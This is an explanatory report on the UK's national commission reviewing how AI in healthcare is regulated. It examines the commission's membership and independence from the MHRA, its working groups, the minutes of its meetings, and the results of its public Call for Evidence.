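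| Neil Lawrence | DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge; chief scientist, Trent AI | Machine learning |
| Cathie Sudlow | Director of the Usher Institute, University of Edinburgh | Large studies of population health |
| Vish Ratnasuriya | Family doctor; chair of Our Health Partnership | General practice and its use of digital tools |
| Gabriella Spinelli | Director of RADIANT-CERSI, a research centre at Brunel University of London | Regulatory science for digital health |
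| Richard Susskind | President of the Society for Computers and Law; Commonwealth special envoy for justice and AI | Law; the effect of AI on the professions |
| Barry Stein | Chief clinical innovation officer, Hartford HealthCare, Connecticut | Radiology; introducing AI in hospitals |

### Two more commissioners

At least two other people sat with the 12. Paul Goldsmith, a consultant neurologist and a non-executive director of the MHRA, attended the first six meetings, starting in October 2025. Raymond Chua, the head of Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, joined in November, when the MHRA marked his name "(New)" in the minutes. The minutes list both men alongside the other commissioners and do not describe either as an observer.

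At the launch, the UK government promised to add any further members to the web page "in due course", but in April 2026 the page still listed only the original 12. Anyone who relied on it would not have known that a member of the MHRA's board was helping to write advice for the MHRA. That information was published only at the bottom of the minutes.

The Core Commission therefore had 14 members from November until at least March 2026. The MHRA seems to have still counted Chua as a contributor when it announced the final report, since it mentioned contributors from Singapore.

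Judging by their attendance, the commissioners took the work seriously. At least 12 came to each of the first six meetings, all 14 came in December and January, and eight missed none. Lawrence, the group's leading specialist in machine learning, missed two. One was the March meeting, where an MHRA official explained how manufacturers could plan software changes in advance, and the commissioners asked what performance data regulators would see.

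### Doctors, academics and patients

Doctors were the largest group. At least six of the 14 commissioners had medical training, and five of those were still practising. Four commissioners had their main posts in universities. None of the listed posts was in nursing, pharmacy or social care. This is a gap, because a nurse may well be the first to notice that a monitoring tool has missed a patient getting worse.

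After the first meeting, Ratnasuriya (2025) wrote in *Between Innovation and Integrity* of feeling "impostor syndrome" among experts from ethics, engineering, law, policy and patient advocacy. The Commission did include all these fields, but it had very few members from some of them.

Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner, was the main advocate for patients. In the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026), she described her role as ensuring that "patient voices are heard and acted on". She is also a doctor and a public official. Nobody sat on the Core Commission as a patient, a carer or a representative of a patients' charity, although the government had promised "patient advocates" at the launch.

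Patients did contribute to the Commission's work in other ways. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, belonged to one of the working groups, and thousands of people gave their views during the year. But giving evidence doesn't let a patient take part in the commissioners' decisions. She can use a questionnaire to ask to be told whenever AI is used in her care, but she can't object at the meeting if the commissioners decide that telling her every time would be impractical.

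Susskind was the only commissioner listed for expertise in law, but the MHRA introduced him as an authority on how AI will change the professions, which is a different specialism from liability for harm to patients. This mattered because the commissioners saw unclear liability as a serious obstacle. The UK government says that by June 2026 the Commission had ordered an outside legal analysis of how existing law applies.

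Nine of the original 12 commissioners worked in the UK, two worked in the United States, and Leite led an international body. Chua was the only commissioner who ran a regulator of medical products, so he could describe from experience how another country's rules worked. In November the commissioners compared approaches in Singapore, the EU and the United States.

The UK members were mostly based in England. Sudlow, in Edinburgh, was the only commissioner with a listed post in Scotland, and none had one in Wales or Northern Ireland. She chaired a working group through which the devolved governments could contribute to the discussion. Northern Ireland had the strongest claim to its own commissioner, because it follows different medical device law from the rest of the UK.

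### Where were Google and Microsoft?

The government's launch announcement promised experts from "big tech companies – like Google and Microsoft", but no commissioner held a post at either firm. Some readers understandably thought otherwise, and Digital Health's *Commission launched to help accelerate NHS use of AI* (2025) described a commission "which includes experts from Google and Microsoft". PYMNTS, drawing on Bloomberg's report, wrote that the commissioners would consult the two companies. The Usher Institute's *Usher Director appointed to new National AI Commission on Healthcare Regulation* referred more vaguely to support from experts "who have worked with global tech companies".

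Google and Microsoft took part as advisers. In March 2026 the MHRA listed Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the organisations in the technology working group. The launch announcement was therefore misleading unless "the Commission" included its working groups. The distinction between advisers and commissioners matters because the commissioners decided what to recommend.

Lawrence's Cambridge professorship is named after DeepMind, Google's AI company, but it is a university post, and the Commission's published documents do not present him as speaking for Google. He also had a business role as chief scientist at Trent AI.

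Anderson spoke for industry more openly. In the launch announcement, he welcomed the chance to bring the Commission "the voice of the private sector", by which he meant health systems, start-ups, innovators and technology companies. Peter Ellingworth, who led the medical technology trade association ABHI, said in the same announcement that he was pleased to help industry play "an active role in shaping supportive regulation". ABHI later joined the technology working group.

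Companies know how often their models change and what it costs to test them, and a regulator that never consults them may write rules nobody can follow. But companies also have an interest in cheaper and faster approval. Keeping the largest firms off the Core Commission while taking their advice was a sensible way to handle this conflict of interest, though it would have worked better if the government had explained the arrangement clearly at the start.

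### What the MHRA controlled

The government and the MHRA came to routinely call the Commission "independent". The health minister Merron used the word in a written answer to the House of Lords in March 2026 (Merron, 2026, *NHS*). The MHRA put it in the headline of its press release for the final report, "Independent Commission led by NHS doctors", and Tallon, the agency's chief executive, called the report "authoritative and independent". But Haris Shuaib, who runs the AI monitoring company Newton's Tree, referred to "the MHRA's expert commission" in a supportive comment printed in the same press release.

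Shuaib's description is more accurate if independence means being separate from the MHRA. The UK government's June 2026 report on the Commission's evidence, which the MHRA produced, sets out the arrangements. The MHRA was the "sponsoring organisation" and supplied the secretariat and operational support, commissioned research and oversaw its delivery. The money came from existing government funding, and neither commissioners nor working group members were paid.

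The Usher Institute described Denniston as chairing the Commission "on behalf of the MHRA". The launch announcement names the commissioners but does not explain how the MHRA found or chose them.

Independence can also mean that commissioners are free to reach conclusions their host would dislike, even if they depend on it for staff and meeting rooms. It is harder to establish whether the Commission had this freedom, and the evidence is mixed.

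The lack of pay probably helped the Commission's independence, because a commissioner with no fee to lose has less reason to please the people who appointed her. But unpaid work also favours people whose employers will let them spend time on it, and nearly everyone on the list held a senior post at an established institution. A patient with a long-term illness or the head of a small charity might have found a year of unpaid meetings much harder to manage. This may partly explain why no such person was on the Core Commission, although the MHRA has not given a reason.

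The secretariat is a more likely source of influence. The commissioners worked largely from discussion papers, and whoever drafts a paper decides which options the meeting considers first. The published minutes do not record who wrote the papers, but they show that MHRA staff were regularly involved. In March 2026 officials helped report the working groups' views to the commissioners, and one gave the presentation on planned software changes, according to the MHRA.

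Tallon took part in at least three of the first six meetings. According to the MHRA's record, he told the commissioners in January that ministers welcomed their work and would provide the support needed to carry out their recommendations. The commissioners were not due to consider those recommendations until May. Most advisers would welcome such a promise, but it may also have made the commissioners think harder about what ministers would be willing to do.

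The minutes contain some evidence that the commissioners did not simply approve what they were given. In February they considered "earned autonomy", under which a company with a good safety record could face fewer checks before selling a new product. This fitted the government's wish for faster approval, but according to the MHRA the commissioners had "a range of views" on whether it was a good idea. They insisted that any new model should start with a clear statement of the problem it would solve, and thought earned autonomy would depend on how well the company monitored its products after sale.

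A month later they discussed giving well-prepared hospitals earlier access to new AI. They again disagreed about the merits, and noted that such a scheme should not reduce manufacturers' responsibility to show that their products are safe. On both occasions Denniston had told them that the MHRA was not actively developing the proposals, so it was fairly easy to disagree with the proposals. The minutes also don't record who argued for what, including whether the MHRA's board member and the Patient Safety Commissioner agreed.

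### Who asked the questions?

The MHRA's control of the research raises a separate concern. The agency enforces the rules that the Commission was reviewing, and it was also commissioning studies of whether those rules worked. An agency in this position might avoid questions that could embarrass it, or give less space to unfavourable findings.

The June evidence report offers some reassurance about the Commission's independence. It includes the finding that current regulatory frameworks "are not well matched to AI", and the MHRA's own product tests exposed gaps in them, so the MHRA clearly did not hide criticism of the rules. However, it was already trying to reform those rules before the Commission existed, so this criticism helped its case. Criticism of the agency's own performance, such as how quickly it acts on reports of faulty devices, would have been a better test of its openness.

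In summarising the evidence in the report, the MHRA wrote that the core challenge was "not whether AI should be more tightly regulated" but how to create rules that support safety and trust while also enabling innovation. That may be right, but it is a policy judgement in a document that says it does not set out policy. Someone who thinks AI in healthcare needs much tighter regulation could fairly complain that the MHRA had set the question aside before the Commission reported.

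The agency took steps that make its influence easier to check. It used outside organisations for much of the work, including the company SurveyOptic, which analysed the responses to the Call for Evidence. It also planned to publish many of the studies in full. Readers can check any summary that seems too kind to the regulator against the original research where it is available.

### The commissioners' other roles

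Several commissioners had roles that connected them to the MHRA or to the evidence. Readers need to know about these roles to judge the advice. The roles do not show that anyone gave biased advice, and people who know a field well usually have connections in it.

Goldsmith had the closest connection to the MHRA. He joined its board in September 2021, according to the UK government's *Four Non-Executive Directors appointed to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency* (2021), and he also chaired the board's Regulatory and Safety Committee. The UK government reappointed him for two years from 1 September 2025, less than four weeks before it announced the Commission.

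Non-executive directors scrutinise the people who run an agency, so Goldsmith may have been willing to criticise the MHRA. He would also have known what it could realistically carry out. But he shared responsibility for the performance of the body the Commission was advising, and the MHRA later highlighted the Commission's call to give it stronger enforcement powers. There are good arguments for those powers, since a regulator needs to be able to act when it finds a dangerous product, but a sceptic would find the arguments more convincing if no member of the MHRA's board had helped to make them.

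From June 2026, Denniston's research centre, CERSI-AI, ran discussions on professional liability with the MHRA and the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the bodies that regulate health professionals. The results were to inform the Commission's recommendations, so Denniston was chairing a group that would weigh evidence his own centre had helped to collect. He was also a non-executive director of the Health Research Authority (HRA), which noted this when it announced that it would support the Commission through a working group.

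Hughes's position was complicated for a different reason. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended that the MHRA become the host of the Patient Safety Commissioner, as HTN's *DHSC patient safety review outlines nine recommendations* (2025) reported. Dash hoped this would help the MHRA build on its work in recording harm to patients. The MHRA would then host both the Commission and the office of Hughes, its deputy chair. This prospect has had no obvious effect on her public warnings about AI.

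Leite was a commissioner, and his organisation, HealthAI, also belonged to the health systems working group, which advised the commissioners. The overlap is probably harmless, but it gave the agency two ways to make the same point.

### The Health Foundation's two roles

Dixon was a commissioner, and the charity she ran, the Health Foundation, was the Commission's research partner. Her case is the easiest to examine because the government announced this arrangement on the first day. The foundation reviewed existing evidence and ran workshops with members of the public, and Dixon then helped to decide how much weight this research should carry.

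Weak evidence could face less scrutiny than it should, even if everyone acted in good faith. A commissioner who thought the workshops had involved too few people to support a recommendation would find it awkward to say so in front of the chief executive whose staff had organised them. The chief executive would also have a natural reason to defend her staff's work.

The Health Foundation, however, is a charity and was not selling an AI product that the new rules would affect. It carried out the workshops with the polling company Ipsos and published the research under its own name on the same day as the Commission's report, so outsiders could check the methods and compare the findings with the recommendations. The researchers' closeness to the commissioners may even have been useful, because they could immediately correct a commissioner who misunderstood a finding.

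The minutes do not record Dixon recusing herself when the commissioners discussed her organisation's work, but they are too brief to rule it out. When the final report came out, she warned about the NHS's capacity, which suggests that she did not see her task as promoting the report.

### Interests and outside scrutiny

Many public advisory bodies publish a register of their members' interests, such as shares, consultancy work and research grants. The Commission's web page did not have one in April 2026, and the minutes of the first six meetings do not mention any declarations. The MHRA may have collected declarations privately, but if so, the public had no easy way to see them.

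This matters more than the commissioners' job titles. The posts in the table were all public, so most readers could work out what an employer might want, but not whether a commissioner owned shares in a company that makes AI scribes or whether a technology firm had paid for a commissioner's research. There may have been no such interests to declare.

Parliament does not seem to have questioned the government closely about the Commission's independence. In October 2025 the health minister told MPs in a written statement that the government had established the Commission (Smyth, 2025, *Monday 13th October 2025*). Merron called it independent in March 2026, but she was answering a question about whether AI companies tell the MHRA when they change their models, not one about the commissioners.

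Published criticism was also mostly about issues other than the commissioners' interests. Lawyers at Burges Salmon worried about delay, and the Royal College of Physicians objected to the MHRA's decision on scribes. Complaints about the commissioners' interests were rare or absent, so the MHRA does not appear to have replied to any. The closest it came to a defence was in the June report, where it openly described its role as sponsor and evidently saw no contradiction in calling the Commission independent.

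The government's response to the final report does not settle how independent the Commission was either. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, 26 days after the Commission published them, in a 42-page document that the MHRA put on its own website. The *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) again describes the Commission as independent. Officials probably knew what the Commission would recommend, since Tallon chaired a working group that included Downing Street and the health department. Such close contact makes advice easier to carry out, but it also makes ministers less likely to receive advice they do not want. One would expect complete acceptance in either case.

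## How did the Commission work, and who advised it?

The commissioners considered roughly one topic a month, usually after four working groups had discussed it. The groups commented on a paper setting out proposals, and the Core Commission then considered the paper and the comments together. Most of the outside organisations gave their views through these groups. The MHRA's March 2026 membership list has 85 entries for the groups, compared with 14 commissioners, although NHS England and the University of Glasgow each appear in two groups.

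### The four working groups

| Working group | Chair | Entries | Main kinds of member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Whitehall | Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive | 13 | Government departments, regulators, national health bodies |
| Devolved Authorities | Cathie Sudlow | 10 | Governments, health services and universities in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| Health Systems | Henrietta Hughes | 31 | Hospitals, professional bodies, universities, charities, device certifiers |
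| Technology | Neil Lawrence | 31 | Technology companies, device makers, advisers, investors |

Between December and March, all four groups discussed the same topic before each meeting, so a civil servant in Cardiff and an employee of Apple could comment on the same proposal.

Tallon's group brought together most of the national bodies that would have to act on the Commission's advice. It included the health and science departments, Downing Street, NHS England, NICE, the Care Quality Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office, NHS Resolution and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the government. It is a little odd that the list omits the Treasury and the Ministry of Justice, because hospitals would need money to monitor their software and the commissioners had decided early on that unclear liability was a serious obstacle.

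The Health Research Authority (HRA), another member, wrote that it had asked the Commission for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research (HRA, 2026). A hospital that tries a new tool on its patients and compares the results with the previous year's may be doing research, which needs formal approval, or only checking the quality of its own service, which usually doesn't. The distinction becomes more important if products go on sale earlier, because more of the evidence about them would then come from ordinary patients.

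Sudlow's group had four members from Wales, three from Scotland and two from Northern Ireland, plus the Academy for Healthcare Science, a professional body for healthcare scientists. Both Northern Irish members came from government departments. No hospital or university there had a seat, even though Northern Ireland's hospitals buy devices under different law from the rest of the UK.

Hughes wrote on the MHRA's blog that she had tried to make sure her group took the patient's point of view. The group included the General Medical Council and the Nursing and Midwifery Council, the royal colleges for family doctors and radiologists, seven universities or their research centres, and policy organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Tony Blair Institute. National Voices was the only member that mainly represents patients.

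All four hospital trusts in the group were in London. They included large teaching hospitals with research staff, such as Moorfields and Guy's and St Thomas'. A small district hospital with two people in its IT safety team would probably have given a different view of whether hospitals could monitor AI themselves. The NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, could speak for such hospitals, but only indirectly.

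The group also included BSI, Scarlet and TÜV SÜD, which certify medical devices. They know from experience how long assessments take and what manufacturers get wrong. They also earn fees from checking devices before sale, so they had a commercial interest in any proposal to do some of those checks after sale instead.

### Technology companies and their advisers

The technology group was as large as the health systems group but had a very different mix of members. The MHRA gave names without descriptions, so any sorting of members by type is approximate.

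| Kind of organisation | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies and AI developers | 8 | Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Isomorphic Labs, Microsoft AI, Palantir |
| Makers of devices and health records systems | 3 | Epic, Medtronic, Philips |
| Smaller AI and digital health companies | 7 | Brainomix, Faculty AI, Heidi AI, Newton's Tree, Prof Valmed, Skin Analytics, Visiba UK |
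| Consultants and lawyers | 4 | Accenture, Bristows, Deloitte, Hardian Health |
| Trade and lobby groups | 3 | ABHI, BIVDA, Startup Coalition |
| Investors | 2 | General Catalyst, Proximie (which the MHRA marked "VC", for venture capital) |
| Non-profit | 1 | PATH |
| Hard to place by name | 3 | Insightful Health, Meridian Health, Romilly Life Sciences |

Alphabet owns three of the eight large companies: Google, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. OpenAI is not among the eight. Its absence matters because one of the hardest questions about the device rules is how to treat general chatbots that people ask about their health, and OpenAI makes the best known of them.

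Smaller companies had a reasonable share of the seats. Brainomix makes software that reads brain scans after a stroke, and Skin Analytics makes a tool that looks for skin cancer. Both have taken a product through the device rules, which makes them useful advisers. Heidi makes an AI scribe, so it was advising the Commission while the MHRA was deciding whether scribes like its own were medical devices. Consulting a company on rules that affect it isn't improper, and the MHRA could hardly have understood scribes without talking to their makers. But the public can't see what Heidi or anyone else in the group argued for.

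The membership also affects how much weight to give the praise for the final report. The MHRA's press release included supportive comments from nine outside organisations, listed separately after the commissioners' own. Six of the nine had seats in the working groups: the Health Research Authority, the Royal College of Radiologists, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, ABHI, Philips and Newton's Tree. The business of Newton's Tree is monitoring AI products in NHS hospitals, and its chief executive called the report's emphasis on continuous monitoring "exactly right". He may well be correct, and he has seen more AI tools go wrong in use than most people, but he would also gain from a rule that required more monitoring.

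The MHRA listed organisations but not the people who represented them. Where someone had several affiliations, it gave only the main one. For a professor who also advised a start-up, the list would therefore show only the university. The final report has an annex of declarations of interest, but it came out after the advice was finished.

### The first six meetings

At their first meeting, on 15 October 2025, the commissioners introduced themselves and considered a short document on what good regulation of AI would look like. According to the MHRA's minutes, they discussed safety, fairness, public trust and competitiveness, and treated patient safety as "paramount". Nobody seems to have disagreed, though the aims were general. They decided to plan a call for evidence and to see whether forthcoming surveys of the public and of health workers could include questions for the Commission. A week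 later Ratnasuriya, one of the family doctors on the Commission, described the task more broadly, writing that the question was "how we govern intelligence itself".

The meeting of 20 November covered existing checks and other countries' approaches. The working group chairs reported on their first discussions, and officials presented a research programme and a list of future topics. The MHRA recorded that commissioners could point out major omissions from the list, which gave them some control over an agenda they had not drafted.

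On 15 December the commissioners discussed what happens after a product goes on sale. They divided the subject into four parts: access to data about patients and safety, clinicians' liability and the feedback they get on problems they report, hospitals' ability to monitor products, and products sold directly to the public. One proposal was for "innovation zones", where hospitals could try new monitoring methods before everyone had to adopt them. The MHRA did not record a preference among the proposals.

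At the same meeting, the commissioners considered a paper on the long-term development of AI, including artificial general intelligence, which the minutes describe as systems that may match human health professionals in many areas. They agreed that regulators should prepare now so that such systems could be deployed "quickly and safely". Preparing early is sensible because changing the law takes years. The minutes record no discussion of whether patients would want these systems, or which jobs should stay with people.

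At their meeting on 28 January 2026, the commissioners discussed approval before sale. They agreed that moving some of the burden of proof to after sale could strike a better balance. According to the MHRA, they also discussed registries of devices and "master files" for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products.

Medicines regulators already use master files. A supplier of an ingredient gives the confidential details directly to the regulator, and the drug company that buys the ingredient can refer to the file without seeing it. A similar system for AI could help scribe companies that build on someone else's language model and have no access to the records of how it was trained. The model's developer would file those records once, and every company that used the model could rely on them. The minutes contain no details of how this would work in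 practice. The developer would need a reason to take part, and would have to keep updating the file as the model changed. Several companies that would have to write such files, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had seats in the technology group.

At the fifth meeting, on 23 February, the commissioners discussed "earned autonomy", or lighter checks before sale for companies with a good record. They disagreed about its merits but, according to the MHRA's record, accepted that small changes to the current system, which was "already under significant strain", were unlikely to be enough for AI. They thought the scheme's value would depend on how regulators judged responsible behaviour and how much freedom they gave companies in return.

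A company's record is evidence about its managers and systems, but weaker evidence about a new product of a different kind. A firm that has sold a reliable X-ray tool for five years may have no experience with chatbots for patients. Earned autonomy would therefore be easier to defend for a new version of the X-ray tool than for a chatbot.

At the sixth meeting, on 20 March, the commissioners moved on to the idea of accrediting well-prepared hospitals for earlier access to new AI. They were divided on its merits again, but the MHRA recorded more agreement on what such a scheme would need:

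- definitions of "AI readiness" and of a "novel" AI system;
- a way of matching the requirements to the risk;
- incentives for hospitals to move up through the levels of accreditation;
- better monitoring of products that hospitals adopt at an early stage.

Members also suggested a faster way to settle disputes, which the minutes say was to prevent long court cases from interrupting early access to the products. Injured patients might also welcome a quick settlement, but the procedure would have to be designed so that its speed did not disadvantage them.

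An MHRA official then spoke about predetermined change control plans, which cover planned software changes. The commissioners asked whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology, and agreed that the plans should include monitoring after sale. Looking further ahead, they also wanted to consider how to build monitoring into AI systems that can create other AI systems.

None of the six sets of minutes names an outside speaker. The commissioners heard from one another, from the working group chairs and from MHRA staff. A summit planned for March was to bring the commissioners together with working group members and include guest lectures, but the February minutes do not name the lecturers and the March minutes do not mention the summit.

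### AI agents and the meetings after March

The commissioners planned to discuss professional practice and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision) in April, and their draft recommendations in May. On 22 June, HSJ, a trade publication for health service managers, published an account of the agentic AI discussion in *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026). HSJ had seen the minutes of what it called the Commission's latest meeting.

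The paper before the commissioners proposed tiers of regulation, with stricter rules for systems that act more independently. The commissioners welcomed the idea but thought autonomy might not be the only thing that mattered. Software that only suggests a chemotherapy dose is more dangerous than software that sends appointment reminders on its own, if a tired doctor is likely to accept the suggestion.

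They also advised that AI systems should progress as human professionals do, by showing they can handle simple work before taking on riskier tasks. For example, an agent might spend a year booking follow-up appointments before anyone let it change a prescription. The final report recommended a similar approach for new AI models, and the MHRA compared it to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.

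The comparison with doctors is helpful up to a point, but an AI agent, unlike a junior doctor, may be switched to a new model after a year of good work. Its record would then partly reflect a system that no longer exists. A regulator using this approach would have to decide which updates send the agent back to an earlier stage, a problem close to the one the MHRA already had with software changes.

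Human supervision may also be weaker than it looks. In September, ai@cam at Cambridge warned that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made. If so, an agent could pass through its supervised stage without anyone properly checking its work.

### What the minutes leave out

The MHRA published only summaries of the key points from the core group's meetings, as it had said it would. Each summary is two or three pages long, and much of that is the attendance list. The summaries do not attribute opinions to individual commissioners, record votes or include the discussion papers, so "members expressed a range of views" could mean that one person objected or that half the group did.

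Advisory groups often work this way. People speak more freely when they know nobody will quote them, and a commissioner can change her mind without embarrassment. But outsiders can't trace a recommendation to the person or organisation that pressed for it. Tracing the working groups' influence is even harder, because the MHRA did not promise to publish summaries of their meetings. Palantir and the Royal College of Radiologists both advised the Commission, but readers can't find out whether they agreed about anything.

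The attendance lists cover only commissioners, so they do not show how many officials were present. Tallon, for example, spoke in December but is not on that day's list. Someone evidently wrote or edited the 28 January minutes later, because they describe the Call for Evidence as having "closed on Monday 2nd February", five days after the meeting. This is harmless here, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the minutes' exact wording.

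### From launch to report

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | The government announces the Commission |
| 15 October | First meeting: aims |
| 20 November | Second meeting: existing checks and liability |
| 15 December | Third meeting: monitoring after sale |
| 19 December | The Call for Evidence opens |
| 28 January 2026 | Fourth meeting: approval before sale |
| 2 February | The Call for Evidence closes |
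| 23 February | Fifth meeting: the role of developers |
| 20 March | Sixth meeting: the role of hospitals, and early access |
| March and April | Public workshops |
| 20 May | Date set for an open online session with the Commission's leaders |
| 11 June | Summary of the Call for Evidence published |
| 29 July | The MHRA publishes its guidance on AI scribes |
| 10 September | Final report |
| 6 October | The government accepts all 44 recommendations |

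The commissioners kept closely to their plan of monthly meetings at least until March, meeting six times in just over five months. In April Hughes wrote that the recommendations were still "on track" for the summer, but in its June evidence report the Commission promised them for late summer. They came out 349 days after the launch, within Denniston's original estimate of up to a year.

Unfinished work probably explains most of the delay. Discussions on professional liability began only in June, when the outside legal analysis was still under way. The commissioners also planned to spend the summer testing their emerging recommendations on people outside the Commission. A delay of a few weeks seems reasonable, given how little they had settled about liability by June.

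The order of events is more concerning than the delay. The commissioners discussed post-sale monitoring four days before the Call for Evidence opened, and reached their consensus on pre-sale approval five days before it closed. The public workshops came later still, and in February the commissioners advised on which regulatory approaches and uses of AI the workshops should test. The commissioners' early thinking must therefore have come mostly from the discussion papers, the working groups and their own experience.

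They could still change their minds, since they were not due to consider the recommendations until May and kept working on them over the summer. Having definite proposals to show people was also useful, because a member of the public can say more about a particular scheme than about regulation in general. But someone who answered the questionnaire in January to argue for much stricter checks before sale was writing to a group that already leaned the other way.

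## What did the Call for Evidence ask and find?

The Call for Evidence was a questionnaire from the Commission that anyone in the UK or abroad could answer, as an individual or for an organisation. The MHRA issued it on Thursday 18 December 2025, three days after the commissioners' third meeting. The MHRA's June 2026 summary of the responses gives the opening date as "Thursday 19 December", but the 19th was a Friday, and Health Tech World's *MHRA seeks input on AI regulation at 'pivotal moment' for healthcare* (2025) reported the launch on the 18th. The questionnaire closed on 2 February 2026, after about six and a half weeks that included Christmas.

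### Eight questions

The questionnaire had eight policy questions, and people could skip any of them.

| Question | Subject | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much the UK's rules for AI in healthcare need to change | A choice from "no change" to "complete overhaul", or "unsure" |
| 2 | Whether the rules are sufficient in five areas | A five-point scale for each area |
| 3 | How the rules affect innovation | A choice from "too restrictive" to "too loose" |
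| 4 | How to give the NHS fast access to safe and effective AI | Up to 500 words |
| 5 | How to monitor products after sale | Up to 500 words |
| 6 | Whether the law on liability can handle AI | "Sufficient", "gaps exist", "insufficient" or "unsure" |
| 7 | How companies, hospitals and clinicians should share responsibility | Up to 500 words |
| 8 | Who should be liable when a patient is harmed | Up to 500 words |

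The wording of Question 3 limits what its answers can mean. It puts innovation and patient safety at opposite ends of one scale, defining "too restrictive" as stifling innovation and "too loose" as risking patient safety. But rules can do both, for example by holding up a safe X-ray tool for a year while leaving a risky chatbot unchecked, and the question had no option for people who believed this.

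BCS (2026), the professional body for people who work in IT, was in roughly this position. It ticked "somewhat restrictive", yet strongly disagreed that the safety standards were sufficient. It explained that some companies could certify their own products as class I when the products probably belonged in a higher class. It also said that small firms struggled with the cost and limited capacity of approved bodies.

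The Call for Evidence assumed in Question 4 that the NHS should get AI quickly. It did not ask whether the NHS should use more AI, or which jobs the NHS should keep for people. According to the MHRA's summary, some respondents doubted anyway whether AI was suitable for certain kinds of care.

The MHRA also provided background notes, with a plain-English version for people who did not know the rules. This version said that an AI tool used for medical purposes "is treated as a medical device". It did not explain that the rules depend on what the manufacturer intends the tool for, so a general chatbot can fall outside them however many patients consult it. Anyone who relied on this version would have thought the rules covered more than they do, which makes it more striking that most of the public still called them too loose.

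The MHRA designed questions 7 and 8, and a final box for other evidence, for "broader perspectives", and suggested that people could focus on these if they preferred. The most quoted results for the public come from questions 1 to 3, where respondents were asked to judge the existing rules.

### Who answered

The MHRA counted 761 unique responses. In April, Hughes had written on the MHRA's blog that there were more than 770, a third of them from patients and the public, which would be roughly 250. Of those who said how they were responding, 511 were individuals and 238 spoke for organisations.

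Among the individuals, 49% were women and 38% were men, and most of the rest did not give their gender. About 60% were White British, and 17% preferred not to give their ethnicity. The questionnaire did not ask about age, health or where in the UK people lived, so nobody can tell whether the results include more than a few people in their eighties, who use the NHS a great deal.

Most of the organisations (62%) did not develop healthcare AI, while 21% were working on a product and 16% had one on the market. The MHRA's list contains more names than there were responding organisations, because some individuals gave their employer's name. It includes Microsoft, AstraZeneca, the Royal College of Nursing, the mental health charity Mind, the charity Friends, Families and Travellers, and at least one family doctors' surgery.

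At least nine of the 31 members of the Commission's technology working group are also on the list, among them Heidi, Newton's Tree and ABHI, so the questionnaire was not fully independent of the advice the commissioners were already getting. The MHRA reported simple percentages, so a royal college answering for all its members counted the same as one patient.

### Reform, safety and strictness

Most respondents wanted large changes. Half chose "significant reform" and 21% chose "complete overhaul", which meant replacing the rules entirely, as Medical Device Network reported. Among healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and industry, 54% to 59% of each group chose significant reform. Among patients and the public, 34% chose significant reform and 35% chose a complete overhaul.

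About 69% of respondents from the public chose one of these two answers calling for big changes, compared with 71% of all respondents. However, a larger share of the public thought the existing rules were not worth keeping. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported the public's 34% and 35% as the figures for all respondents, which makes support for starting again look much wider than it was.

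Question 2 asked whether the rules were sufficient in five areas. The table shows how many people disagreed or strongly disagreed. The totals come from Medical Device Network and the ranges from the MHRA.

| Area | All respondents | Lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance standards | 73% | 58% to 81% |
| Data privacy and governance | 61% | 37% to 82% |
| Transparency | 71% | 54% to 83% |
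| Requirements for clinical evidence | 61% | 57% to 65% |
| Post-market surveillance | 65% | 61% to 68% |

The groups were furthest apart on data. Among the public, 82% thought the rules fell short, and 57% felt this strongly. In industry, more people thought the rules were sufficient (48%) than not (37%). Companies may have been thinking about the agreements they have to sign before seeing any patient records, and the public about who ends up with those records.

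Industry was also less worried about safety. Most companies accepted that the standards were not sufficient, but only 5% strongly disagreed that the standards were sufficient, compared with 46% of the public.

Respondents agreed most closely on post-market surveillance. This supports the commissioners' interest in stronger checks after sale, but not their idea of moving some of the burden of proof to that stage. The questionnaire covered whether monitoring was good enough, but not whether people would accept lighter checks before sale in exchange for more monitoring.

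The answers on clinical evidence don't settle this either, because people could tick the same box for opposite reasons. In its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in healthcare consultation*, the Faculty of Public Health strongly disagreed that the requirements were sufficient and wanted companies to show how their products performed in ordinary use and for different groups of patients. The trade association techUK also strongly disagreed, but complained that regulators put too much weight on large packages of evidence before sale. Both answers count towards the 61%, so the figure does not mean 61% wanted companies to produce more evidence.

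On question 3, 77% of the public called the rules "somewhat loose" or "too loose". In industry, 65% called them restrictive, including 18% who said "too restrictive". Healthcare professionals were more likely to call the rules loose (52%) than restrictive (37%), while healthcare providers, the organisations many of them work for, were more likely to call them restrictive (48%) than loose (38%). This may be because hospitals have to buy the products and handle the paperwork, while doctors have to decide whether to believe the results.

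Few respondents in any group thought the existing law on liability was sufficient. Three-quarters of public respondents called it unfit for AI, as did about half of healthcare professionals and providers. Industry respondents were less critical, with 62% saying existing laws worked in most cases but left gaps and 14% saying they were sufficient.

### What people wrote

The MHRA summarised the written answers using phrases such as "some respondents" and gave no numbers, so readers cannot tell how common each idea was.

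Many people wanted rules that match the risk of each product, stronger clinical evidence and better coordination between regulators. Others wanted faster approval and clearer guidance on how to document each version of a product. Some blamed NHS purchasing for delaying promising tools. According to techUK, a supplier that has met the device rules may still face similar checks at one hospital trust after another, partly because each trust worries about its own liability. To avoid this, techUK proposed a single assessment that the whole NHS could rely on.

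techUK also had a safety argument for lighter rules. If low-risk tools take too long to approve, it warned, busy clinicians may turn to consumer chatbots that nobody has checked for medical use. This could well happen, since a chatbot is free and already on the doctor's phone. But techUK did not estimate how many clinicians would do it, and the argument says little about tools that diagnose or treat, for which techUK itself wanted a fuller route.

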